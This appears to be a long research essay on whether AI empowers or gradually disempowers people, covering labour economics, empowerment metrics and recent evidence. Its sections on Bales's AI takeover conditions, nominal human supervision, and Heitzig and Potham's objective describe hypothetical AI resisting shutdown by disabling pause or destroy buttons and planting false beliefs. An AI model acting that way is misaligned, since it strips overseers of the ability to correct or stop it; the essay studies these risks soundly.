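When AI scores 3, it does every step three times as well as she originally did. She is still worth far more to the firm than before, because she can score 4 on a single step by spending the whole day on it. Her contribution peaks there and collapses once AI improves by another third, to 4, because it then matches her best work and the firm no longer needs her. The upper rows support Narayanan's view, while the last row is the start of what Kulveit and Hadshar call the AI period.

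The example exaggerates the rise because it assumes that the eighth hour on a step helps as much as the first. If her work on a step stopped improving after four hours, her best score would be 2, and AI would catch up with her at that score.

Firms' investment decisions could make the fall more sudden. If automating a task costs $10 million, a firm has more reason to automate the last human task in a job than one of twenty, because only then can it save the whole salary. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* therefore treats lorry drivers, whose job is mostly one task, as more at risk than management consultants, who have seven or eight. A reader's comment under the article warned office workers that they would become more and more valuable "until suddenly, you're not". *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) also gives reason to expect jumps, because much of the gain arrives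 only when AI is good enough to do several neighbouring steps together. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, accepts that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible. A worker at that point is like the insurer's assessor, who is most valuable just before the firm can do without her.

The firm may need fewer architects even while the architect's value is rising, as the town needed fewer carpenters, unless cheaper and better plans attract many new customers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) takes this further with a model in which a job stays human as long as it has at least one core task that AI can't do. Average pay in the surviving jobs can stay steady while the number of those jobs, and people's total income from work, falls towards zero. A hundred architects on $80,000 each might become two on the same pay. The AI researcher François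 Chollet, whom the journalist Derek Thompson quoted in 2026, saw no job that existed in 2022 that AI could yet do from end to end, so by the model's definition all those jobs were still human.

Bottlenecks don't necessarily protect people forever either. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines become more productive as data accumulates. Even when tasks depend on one another, machines eventually do all of them, much as in Restrepo's model. But in one version, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power law, so it falls more and more slowly. For example, if it dropped from a half to a quarter between the tenth and twentieth years, it might not reach an eighth until the fortieth. For a lifetime or more, this would be close to Narayanan's picture, though the paper also finds that wages can stagnate in the long run while the economy grows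 explosively.

### If AI improves itself

In his keynote, Narayanan defends his framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. In 2025 he and Kapoor had written that it would hold even if AI improved itself, although they conceded in a footnote to their guide that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. This is a large exception, because the leading companies are trying to build AI that can improve itself.

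He replies that "self-improvement" could mean very different things. A model might try thousands of small changes to its own design and keep those that work, which he regards as a grander version of something researchers have automated for years. Or it might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. A company could announce the first without being close to the second, and in either case laws, institutions and clinical trials would still take time.

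That is a good reason not to expect the world to change in the week of the announcement, but it is less reassuring about work that people do entirely on computers. An AI that could improve itself might well make itself reliable, and then mainly regulation, trust and habit would keep people in those jobs.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* criticises Narayanan and Kapoor's whole approach. It accepts that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but argues that gradual change need not be normal. AI's effects might arrive slowly at first and still alter what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to know what follows the period they describe. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the industrial revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. This is reasonable,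 but it means their view can't rule out gradual disempowerment, which could take just as long.

### The breakthroughs of autumn 2026

Narayanan said in July that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" in which great scientists find a surprising connection between distant fields. By December, AI systems had proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science, far sooner than most forecasters had expected.

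A computer can check a proof, so these results fit Narayanan's claim that AI does best where success is verifiable. But they are harder to reconcile with his use of creativity as the prime example of what cannot be verified. Proving a conjecture that has defeated specialists for decades requires a new idea, and the models evidently found such ideas by working on problems with checkable answers. Narayanan had presented his views on creativity as hypotheses that needed testing, and this part of his case now looks weak.

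The part of the argument about adoption is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect slow effects even if AI improves quickly. They point to Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 predicted the AI of the following years with what they call eerie accuracy but was wrong about its effects on society, as he has accepted. One forecaster's record is weak evidence, but it suggests that knowing what AI can do is not enough to predict what people will do with it. The drawback of this defence is that only AI's effects on work and institutions can count against their view, however fast AI improves.

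### Supervision in name only

A crane operator can see whether the load has landed in the right place. Someone who supervises AI may be unable to judge its work so easily and may end up approving whatever it proposes, like a tenant with a superintelligent lawyer. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to make most of the decisions that chief executives such as Apple's Tim Cook make now. The post adds that people turned to brain power when machines replaced muscle power, and that it is unclear what they would turn to if AI replaced brain power too.

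Narayanan agrees that people could lose control this way, and much of his advice is about preventing it. He warns against using agents as black boxes that turn a prompt into a finished product. He opposes automating peer review, in which scientists judge one another's papers, because it would give AI control over the direction of research. He also predicts new jobs for people who study AI's solutions and work out how to explain them to others.

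Supervision takes time, and *Four visions of transformative AI success* includes an argument that competition could quickly drive human supervision down to zero. A reply in the same discussion is that adequately supervising even 1 per cent of an AI's decisions would rule out some of the dangers.

Checking a sample works for mistakes that happen often. If an AI makes 10,000 lending decisions and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, a bank that examines 100 at random will find about five bad ones, and has less than a 1 per cent chance of finding none. If the AI makes a single disastrous loan, the bank has a 99 per cent chance of missing it with a sample of the same size. In both cases, the checker must be able to recognise a bad decision.

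## What each framing measures, and where they really disagree

A person who supervises an AI may produce far more than she used to while doing hardly any of the work and having no real say in the result. People can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether she has become more powerful, because they judge her power by different facts.

### One designer over three years

Suppose a designer competes with 19 others for the same clients. In the first year she works alone and produces 10 units of work, each taking her about five weeks. In the second year she still works full time, but an AI agent turns her sketches into finished campaigns, and she produces 100 units. In the third year the agent also comes up with most of the ideas, and output reaches 1,000 units, of which she does 5. Her rivals use similar agents and gain as much as she does.

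| Year | Output | Her own work | Her share of the work | Her rank among 20 designers | Can she stop or redirect the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 8th | Yes |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 8th | Yes |
| 3, if the agent waits for her approval | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 8th | Yes |
| 3, if the agent deals with clients itself | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 8th | No |

The third year appears twice because the last column can differ even when the others are the same. In one version, the agent shows her each campaign before it goes out. In the other, it negotiates with clients and delivers the work, while she sends invoices and makes small corrections.

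Zuckerberg's case rests mainly on the output column, which measures absolute power and shows this designer's output rising a hundredfold. He promises people an agent that works "24/7 on your behalf", as Osmonbekov (2026) reports. People who expect fields to pass from a cyborg period to an AI period look at her share of the work, which has fallen to almost nothing even if she feels more powerful than ever. Kulveit and colleagues worry most about the last column and about what happens when millions of people reach the bottom row together.

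Her rank measures her power relative to other designers, and it hasn't changed. This matters for her income because, if clients spend as much on design as before, the price per unit falls by 99 per cent and she earns the same as in the first year.

Her output has risen and her share has fallen, and these facts are compatible. The two camps disagree about what the last column will show and about what would happen if she left, which isn't in the table. Her share would be 0.5 per cent whether her five units were instructions without which the other 995 would be worthless or corrections that no client would miss.

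### Whether AI's gain is people's loss

The designer's power need not shrink as the agent's abilities grow each year. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) explains why in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* by distinguishing *power-to*, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from *power-over*, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other necessarily loses. But a researcher who cures cancer and grows rich gains power-to, and so do the patients, who can do more once they are well.

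The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that things like money and technology help with almost any goal. This is an argument about power-to, the ability to achieve goals, so it doesn't show by itself that people will lose anything.

Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain a great deal of power-to, and asks how people might then lose power. He distinguishes three kinds of loss:

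- *Domination*: AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people. Not all power-over is like this. A basketball coach can decide how the players train, with their consent and for their benefit, without dominating them.
- *Incapacitation*: people can no longer build good lives, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form relationships.
- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

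One loss can occur without the others. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Nobody is incapacitated, but people have no say in most of what happens. He leaves partly open whether this counts as disempowerment, because the answer depends on how bad it would be.

He ends with ten claims that bear on whether people would lose power as AI gains it. Four concern goals: some AI systems will pursue goals, some of these goals will be so large and long-term that no amount of resources will be enough, people won't be able to make the goals compatible with human flourishing, and the goals will give the systems a reason to seek power. Three concern ability: some of these systems will be much more capable than people, they will outnumber people, and people will voluntarily hand them substantial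 power.

The last three claims concern circumstances. At some stage, AI must be strong enough to control people but still have something to gain from their labour or lose from their resistance. Bales calls this the *Goldilocks zone*. Force must also work better than trade for getting that labour and preventing that resistance, and AI systems must acquire power in ways that take it from others. Radical disempowerment could happen without all ten claims being true, and it wouldn't be certain even if they all were. Bales considers the existing arguments for the strongest claims speculative.

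His analysis concerns a takeover, in which AI systems seize power. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI systems to seek power, so doubts about power-seeking AI are only a weak objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

The two analyses also differ on what happens once AI has no use for people. Bales argues that an AI far beyond the Goldilocks zone has little reason to control people, though it might still take resources they need. Kulveit and colleagues think people are most vulnerable at this point. Bales acknowledges in a note that an AI that gets nothing from people also has one less reason not to harm them.

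### Influence measured in bits

Bales's terms distinguish kinds of power but give no amounts. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed a way to calculate how much influence an agent has, whether it is an animal, a person or a robot. They treated its actions as a message and the later state of the world, as the agent perceives it, as what arrives at the other end of the line. *Empowerment*, in this technical sense, is the most information that the message can carry:

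empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A

In the formula, A is a sequence of actions and S is the state some number of steps later. The *mutual information*, I(A; S), is how many bits S reveals about A on average. One bit distinguishes two equally likely possibilities. Because the formula takes a maximum, it measures what someone could do, not what she actually does. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) instead defines situational disempowerment by outcomes, not capacities.

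If every outcome is reliable, the figure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. A designer who can get any of four posters by asking for it has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and one who can get any of sixteen has 4 bits. Unreliable tools reduce the figure. With two posters to choose from, she has 1 bit if the agent always makes the one she asks for, 0.53 bits if it makes the wrong one a tenth of the time, and 0 bits if it makes the wrong one half the time.

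Now suppose the agent knows her taste so well that it makes the poster she would have wanted, whatever she tells it. She has 0 bits, because her instructions don't change the result. Someone who judges power by results would say the agent serves her perfectly, while someone who judges it by who decides would call her powerless. The difference would matter to her as soon as the agent guessed wrong, because her instructions couldn't correct it.

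### What the bits leave out

A high empowerment score may be of little use to the person who has it. Klyubin and colleagues recognised this. If an animal living in total darkness can produce a flash that it can see, that ability raises the animal's empowerment whether or not the flash is useful.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a more troubling case. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant blocks all four goals but gives her a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. At each step she can flip one switch or leave them all alone, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. Another assistant freezes the switches and lets her reach any one goal at any of the three steps, or none. That gives her only 13 possible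 sequences, or 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximised her empowerment would give her the useless switches instead.

Measuring information also doesn't distinguish a working tool from a miswired one. In another of their examples, a person chooses between two goals, and an interface delivers the one she wants 90 per cent of the time. If someone swaps the wires, she gets the wrong goal. An observer can still learn 0.9 bits about which goal she wanted, but she never gets it. The remote control with unexplained buttons, from *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, is a similar case.

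Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also suggest a way to monitor how much power users of an AI system retain. It uses two figures from the system's logs: how often users get what they want, and how often they would get it by chance. If users succeed 90 per cent of the time when chance would give them 25 per cent, the formula gives a lower bound of 1.4 bits on the information shared between what users want and what happens. If their success rate fell to 50 per cent, the lower bound would fall to 0.2 bits.

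This would be a useful warning sign, but someone has to decide which goals to include and record which one each user was pursuing. The researchers advise against training AI on the score because that would corrupt the measurement. Nor could anyone use the logs to detect the agent that always guesses right and ignores instructions, because its users keep getting what they want.

The score in bits is calculated for one person at a time, so raising one person's score can lower someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in 400 small simulated grids. In each grid, a user and a bystander tried to reach their own targets while an AI assistant moved boxes to help the user. The bystander counted as disempowered if her actions had less influence than they would with an assistant that acted at random.

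This happened in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on what the assistant could do and how it decided to help. The worst results came from assistants that worked out the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps. Assistants with the same abilities that maximised the user's empowerment did the least damage. The researchers also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In the grids where an assistant serving only the user had harmed the bystander, this raised her empowerment about half the time, but the user reached fewer targets.

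These percentages show that an obedient assistant can take power from others without anyone intending it. If the designer's agent books every good printer in the city months ahead, her rivals lose options even though she never asked for that. But the percentages don't indicate how often real assistants would harm bystanders, because a five-by-five grid full of boxes makes collisions likely.

### An objective that protects many people's power

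In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, proposed a goal for AI systems that is meant to avoid both problems. The AI would preserve people's ability to achieve goals, not just to cause effects, and it would do so for many people at once. It wouldn't need to know what anyone currently wants, because it would try to keep a wide range of possible goals within everyone's reach. (Jobst Heitzig also co-wrote the paper with the useless switches, so the criticism of the older measure comes partly from the author of its rival.)

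The AI first estimates, for each goal a person might have, the probability that she would achieve it if she tried, with a deduction for delay. The estimate allows for her mistakes. It then combines these probabilities, C, into a score for her:

individual power = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all goals)

The exponent ζ (zeta) makes reliable options count for more. It must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If the designer can be sure of getting any of four posters, she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, as before. If each attempt works only half the time, she has log₂ (4 × (½)²) = 0 bits, the same as someone who gets one fixed result whatever she does.

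The AI then combines everyone's scores in a way that gives most weight to the people with the least power:

total power = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξ × individual power) over all people)

When ξ (xi) is 1, two people with 1 bit each have a total of 0. If the AI takes away one person's only choice, leaving them with 0 bits, and raises the other to 10 bits, the total falls slightly below 0, whereas a simple sum would rise from 2 to 10. No gain to the second person can make up for the first person's loss.

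With ξ = 1, this protection holds only against gains to one other person. If three people have 1 bit each, large enough gains to two of them can outweigh the third one's loss. Heitzig and Potham prove that the protection extends to 2^ξ − 1 others, so protecting one person's last choice against gains to everyone else on Earth would take a ξ of about 33 if they too had only 1 bit each. Choosing ξ requires a moral judgment about how far a majority may benefit at one person's expense.

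Finally, the AI adds up total power over future times, with penalties for uncertainty and for periods when total power is low. It favours actions that score well but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, in case the score omits something important.

Heitzig and Potham work out what such an AI would do in several simple models. It would limit the number of options it offers, because people choose badly from long menus. It would offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, it would offer about 19 options, and she would pick the one she wanted only 53 per cent of the time. Raising ζ to 3 would shorten the menu to about 10 and improve her success rate to about 70 per cent. A client with one particular poster in mind would probably prefer the shorter menu.

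The AI would also ask people to confirm commands. Suppose the designer makes a mistake one time in ten and slightly prefers quick results. One request for confirmation raises her chance of getting what she wants, adjusted for delay, from 0.89 to 0.96. A second request would lower it slightly, because the added delay would outweigh the benefit of another check. In another model, the AI makes binding promises about its future behaviour, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

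Less reassuringly, an AI whose purpose is to preserve human power could refuse the most important instruction, to shut down, because people would be less powerful without it. In most cases it would let people pause it but disable a button that destroyed it, because destruction would end its help permanently. It might disable the pause button too if it expected people to use it often. In one numerical example, the AI's help raises a person's power from 90 bits to 100, and the AI keeps the pause button working only if it expects her to press it on fewer than about one in 11 occasions.

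Heitzig and Potham point out several of the proposal's other weaknesses. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them achieve more in total. It might also gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. They consider it debatable whether this would be a problem as long as people's own power kept growing, which is again the dispute between absolute and relative power. The formula protects weak people from strong people, but it has no term for the balance of power between people and AI.

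There is very little evidence from practice. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of the idea, included an experiment in a small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between one simulated human and her target. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way, without knowing which square she wanted to reach. The result is encouraging, but the experiment involved no real people and no conflict between people. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people and for independent attempts to find faults.

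### The facts in dispute

Better measures can show when two people are talking about different columns of the designer's table, but they can't settle the factual questions the two sides disagree about.

*Do people still add value?* One could test this by taking the designer away and seeing whether the work got worse. Narayanan expects that for decades to come, it would. Those who expect an AI period think that in more and more fields the work would stay the same or improve. Restrepo thinks the loss would be real but negligible for the economy as a whole.

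*Do people still decide?* One test is to change a person's instructions and see whether the result changes. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing people who supervise AI by sending them work with deliberate faults and counting how many they approve. A reply to the essay warns that this would miss supervisors who notice a fault but do nothing, for instance because they fear legal liability. Altman and Pachocki expect people to go on deciding, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make that harder and harder.

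*Who controls the systems?* The designer may approve every poster and still depend on a company that can change her agent, raise its price or withdraw it. Bales notes that, on one view of domination, having the ability to control someone illegitimately counts as dominating them, even if nobody uses it. By that standard, the company might already dominate her. Zuckerberg relies on competition to limit such power, whereas Aguirre doubts that even the companies could control the most capable systems.

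A person can make decisions without adding value, like an owner who keeps overruling an AI with better judgement than hers, or add value without making decisions, like a courier who follows an app's directions all day. The deepest disagreement is about whether people can keep making decisions once they no longer add value. Kulveit and colleagues think they will eventually lose that power. Their opponents need either to show that people will keep adding value, or to explain what would protect people's power to decide once they don't.

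## What has happened to human work so far

Researchers have mostly compared people working with AI to people working without it, and measured how much longer the work takes without it. Their results bear on the claim that AI makes individuals more powerful, but they don't show how much the person still adds to what the AI could do alone. Researchers have seldom tested that by having the AI do the same work without a person.

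### Programmers who won't work without AI

There is more evidence about software development than about any other kind of work, but the best-known study is out of date. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they already worked on, randomly choosing whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took about 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers thought it had saved them time.

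In August 2025 METR began another trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI and the new recruits 4 per cent less, but both results were compatible with no effect. METR (2026) considers the figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing from the experiment.

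More developers than before declined to take part in METR's study, since they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours and a person twenty. Another finished none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI.

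Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 10 hours without AI and 9 with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI would cut her total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37 per cent. If she keeps the last two tasks out of the experiment, the researchers will measure a 10 per cent saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away some people who would otherwise have accepted the restriction. And developers who used agents found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while they waited.

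The refusals are evidence that these developers value working with AI, since they turned down paid work on tasks of their own choosing. But the refusals don't show how much faster AI made anyone. One participant compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, and may have missed the comfort as well as the speed.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders, and asked separately how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the dashboard hardly matters to her project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. One version asked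 how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them.

In a version of METR's survey that asked about three dates, respondents reported a median gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. If these figures were right, individuals' absolute power would be growing quickly. METR gives several reasons to doubt them. Its own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged AI's effect in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents reported at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

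The figure for March 2025 is also hard to reconcile with METR's first trial, which was running that month and found that AI slowed people down. Both results could be correct, since the two groups did different work, but the developers in the trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points on average. An error of that size could explain all of the gain that survey respondents remember from 2025, though probably not all of the gain they report now.

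### More code, but hardly more software

An engineer who writes code faster helps her employer only if the rest of the firm can use the code. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) tested whether firms can, using records of about 300 million work events, such as code submissions, completed tasks and calendar meetings. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, and cover 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026.

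Firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare each firm's change after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted it. If coding rose by 40 per cent among adopters and by 10 per cent at the other firms, for example, they would attribute the difference to AI. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects took, and that this had little to do with how fast firms were growing. That is plausible, but firms with slow legal approval may well be slow in other ways too.

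They studied agents and also assistants, simpler tools that suggest code while an engineer types or answer her questions.

| Measure | Change after adopting assistants | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (batches of changes submitted for review) | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
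| Completed tasks and projects | Small rise (not significant) | Small rise (not significant) |

The last row is the closest to what a firm sells, because a task counts as complete only when the code is in use. For agents, the data rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent, which is well below the 30 per cent rise in lines of code. To check whether engineers were completing bigger tasks instead of more of them, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer. They found no change in the average predicted time.

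They trace the missing output to code review, in which engineers check one another's proposed changes (pull requests) before the firm uses them. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of pull requests for revision. Suppose a team spends 100 hours a week reviewing 100 pull requests. With agents it submits 123, and each takes 10 per cent longer to check, so the team needs 135 hours. Unless the engineers take the extra 35 hours from other work, they will review only 91 pull requests, fewer than before.

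Every file had to wait for the insurer's assessor, and these reviewers are in much the same position. Their role is some of the best evidence that people still add value in software, but it isn't conclusive, since a firm might keep a human check out of habit. The reviewers are sending back a larger share of changes, which suggests that they are finding real faults.

Slow reviewers can't be the whole explanation. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports figures from CircleCI, whose software builds and tests code automatically. Across 28 million runs, activity rose by 59 per cent, but the median team got 7 per cent less code into its main branch, the shared version from which teams usually release their products. Only 70.8 per cent of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. Machines run these tests, so the failures suggest that the code is worse, or at least that teams submit it before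 it is ready.

Narayanan would recognise this pattern from the factories that bought electric motors but kept their old layout. The economist Daron Acemoglu, quoted in Fortune, similarly argues that productivity gains from any technology require organisational changes, further investment and better-trained workers. On this view, the software firms have changed one stage of their work but have not yet redesigned the rest.

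Firms might redesign the process by having AI do the reviews too. Output could then rise sharply, and engineers would lose the step that makes them hard to replace. The data stop in March 2026, so they can't show whether firms have since begun to do this or how well it works. The study also measures average effects, so it can't show whether a few firms have already solved the problem.

### How much people leave to the AI

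The figures on software output show where work gets stuck, but not who makes the decisions. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index offers some evidence on this. It scored autonomy on a five-point scale, and the scores were 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, the company's product for office tasks. For scripts and short pieces of code, the gap was 0.53 points.

Claude Code users delegate more, and their more frequent use of the strongest models doesn't fully explain why. Among sessions that used the same model, Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher on delegation. People apparently hand over more decisions when a product makes it easy, even if the AI is no more capable.

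Anthropic reports that most use of Claude a year earlier was conversation, and that long agentic tasks are now a growing share. This shift alone would increase delegation. If Claude Code's share of all sessions rose from a tenth to a half, the average score would rise by about 0.15 points, even if nobody changed how they used either product. The trend since 2025 is therefore probably towards automation, but its size is hard to establish, partly because Anthropic changed its methods in June to keep up with the new products.

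Companies can also build Claude into their own software through a programming interface, or API. A program then sends the requests, and an employee may write the instructions once without seeing the individual answers. A retailer could process 10,000 refund requests this way while its staff read only the complaints. The comparison between chat and Claude Code doesn't cover this kind of use, where people could do a much smaller share of the work than in either.

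Within chat and Cowork, people seem to stay involved in the most valuable work. When conversations were about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much text per turn as it did for tasks from the worst-paid third, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic interprets this as closer to augmentation than to replacement, because users did not do less work when Claude did more.

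The kinds of output that take the most computing, such as apps, are also those in which people leave the most decisions to Claude. Someone can meet with an architect many times and still leave most of the design to her. The number of turns measures effort and the autonomy score measures who decides, but neither shows whether the result would have been worse if the person had said nothing after the first request.

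### Small teams and missing jobs

If AI lets one person do the work of two, a firm can produce twice as much or employ half as many people. So far, the firms that Chen and Stratton studied don't seem to have done much of either. Adopting AI agents had no detectable effect on total employment, and the data rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent. The estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent.

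The gains might be larger in very small companies, which have fewer reviewers to wait for and fewer procedures to change. In METR's survey, people at startups reported larger increases in the value of their work from AI than other respondents did. Anthropic found that conversations about starting a business peak at weekends, when people with jobs have time to plan one. Chen and Stratton's data would mostly miss such ventures, since the data cover about 1,000 workers per firm and a founder who works alone has little need for software that tracks engineering teams.

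One person with AI doesn't fully replace a team of specialists. In a Harvard Business School experiment that O'Reilly describes, 78 workers used AI for tasks outside their expertise. AI helped them all equally in coming up with ideas. But when they carried out the work, those whose skills were furthest from the task did 13 per cent worse than experts.

For a founder who can't afford a marketing specialist, marketing that is 13 per cent worse may be a bargain. She gains power in absolute terms because she can run a business that would once have needed several employees. Any specialist she would otherwise have hired loses income, like the café owner's web developer. In Anthropic's user survey, 27 per cent reported saving money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. Each such saving is a lost sale for someone else, unless the user could never have paid for the service.

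Losses of this kind would take the form of jobs that are never created, and there are signs of this in the United States. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*, estimated that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to employers not hiring people rather than laying them off, and it names AI as a possible cause.

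AI is unlikely to explain all of the decline. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old, and hardly any employer had an AI agent that could finish a task alone, so something else must have started it. Firms may have hired too many office workers during the pandemic, or cut back when interest rates rose. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

This estimate and the finding of no effect on employment at software firms can both be correct. Chen and Stratton compare firms that adopted AI with firms that had not yet done so, which is a good way to separate AI from other causes but would miss any effect that both groups shared. If firms without AI agents also stopped recruiting graduates because they expected to have agents soon, the comparison would not detect that drop in recruitment. The national figures would include it, but mixed with the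 effects of everything else that happened to the economy.

If employers do shrink their staff by not hiring, people could lose bargaining power with little open conflict. Workers who face dismissal can strike or go to the newspapers, but a graduate who gets no reply to her applications has no job to walk out of and can't tell whether AI had anything to do with it. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' account of people losing power gradually, without any single decision to oppose, although the missing jobs are not yet evidence that AI has caused such a loss.

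### Mathematics between August and October

In most jobs, teamwork between people and AI is too recent to say how long it will last. Mathematics has moved faster. In *Centaur Math* (2026), Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who studies how hard problems are to compute, described the state of the field as of 19 August. Mathematicians could still prove theorems that AI could not, and AI had proved some that mathematicians had not, but the two were strongest working together. He compared AI to a fairly good PhD student with very broad knowledge who still needs direction, encouragement and verification.

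He thought the field had entered a period like the one human-computer teams had enjoyed in chess, which he noted had been short. He called the next stage "Math AGI", in which, with rare exceptions, no human could solve a problem that AI could not. A mathematician who needed a proof would then have to pay for more computing or wait for a better model.

In August, Fortnow did not think that AI could yet "think outside the box", though he added that its box was very large. Two months later, AI overturned one of the main assumptions of his field, about a logic problem called 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether some set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of the choices. Trying every combination of n choices takes 2ⁿ attempts, and most computer scientists believed that the time needed by any method must grow exponentially with n. According to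 Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method on 16 October with no human input.

A PhD student who did that would no longer need much direction. The result shows that on at least one famous problem, AI could supply the central idea by itself. It doesn't refute Fortnow's claim that teams are strongest overall, because a mathematician working with the same model might have found the method sooner. Fortnow's example of a problem that would need a completely new approach was P versus NP, a deeper question about computation, and it remains open.

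Other results from the same month also had little visible human input. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of papers that named no human authors. One contained a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. A spokesperson told *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, that this paper carried no names because it was the work of everyone at the company. Human experts worked through the proof afterwards. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), this set it apart from other recent AI proofs, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

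People can contribute to a result without being named as its authors. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine, pointed out that OpenAI's model relied on difficult mathematics that people had produced when it disproved a famous conjecture in geometry in May, but he thought no human should get credit for the solution itself. People's past work can remain essential to AI while their present work becomes less and less essential, and only their present work gives them bargaining power.

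### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis by working with Claude. The hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, is roughly that prime numbers never stray far from their expected average frequency. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

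Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge set the direction. He had Claude and himself try to combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simplified version of the problem, then guided them to the corresponding situation in the real one. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

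He gave one of what he said were tens of examples. Mathematicians already had a proof of a similar hypothesis for a different kind of number system. That proof depends on multiplicity, the number of times over that a function equals zero at one point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Ideas from the simplified problem led the pair to look for a substitute in a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested making the chain as long as the square root of the length of the sum they were studying, so a sum of a million terms would need a chain of a thousand. Alpöge expected this one-line suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

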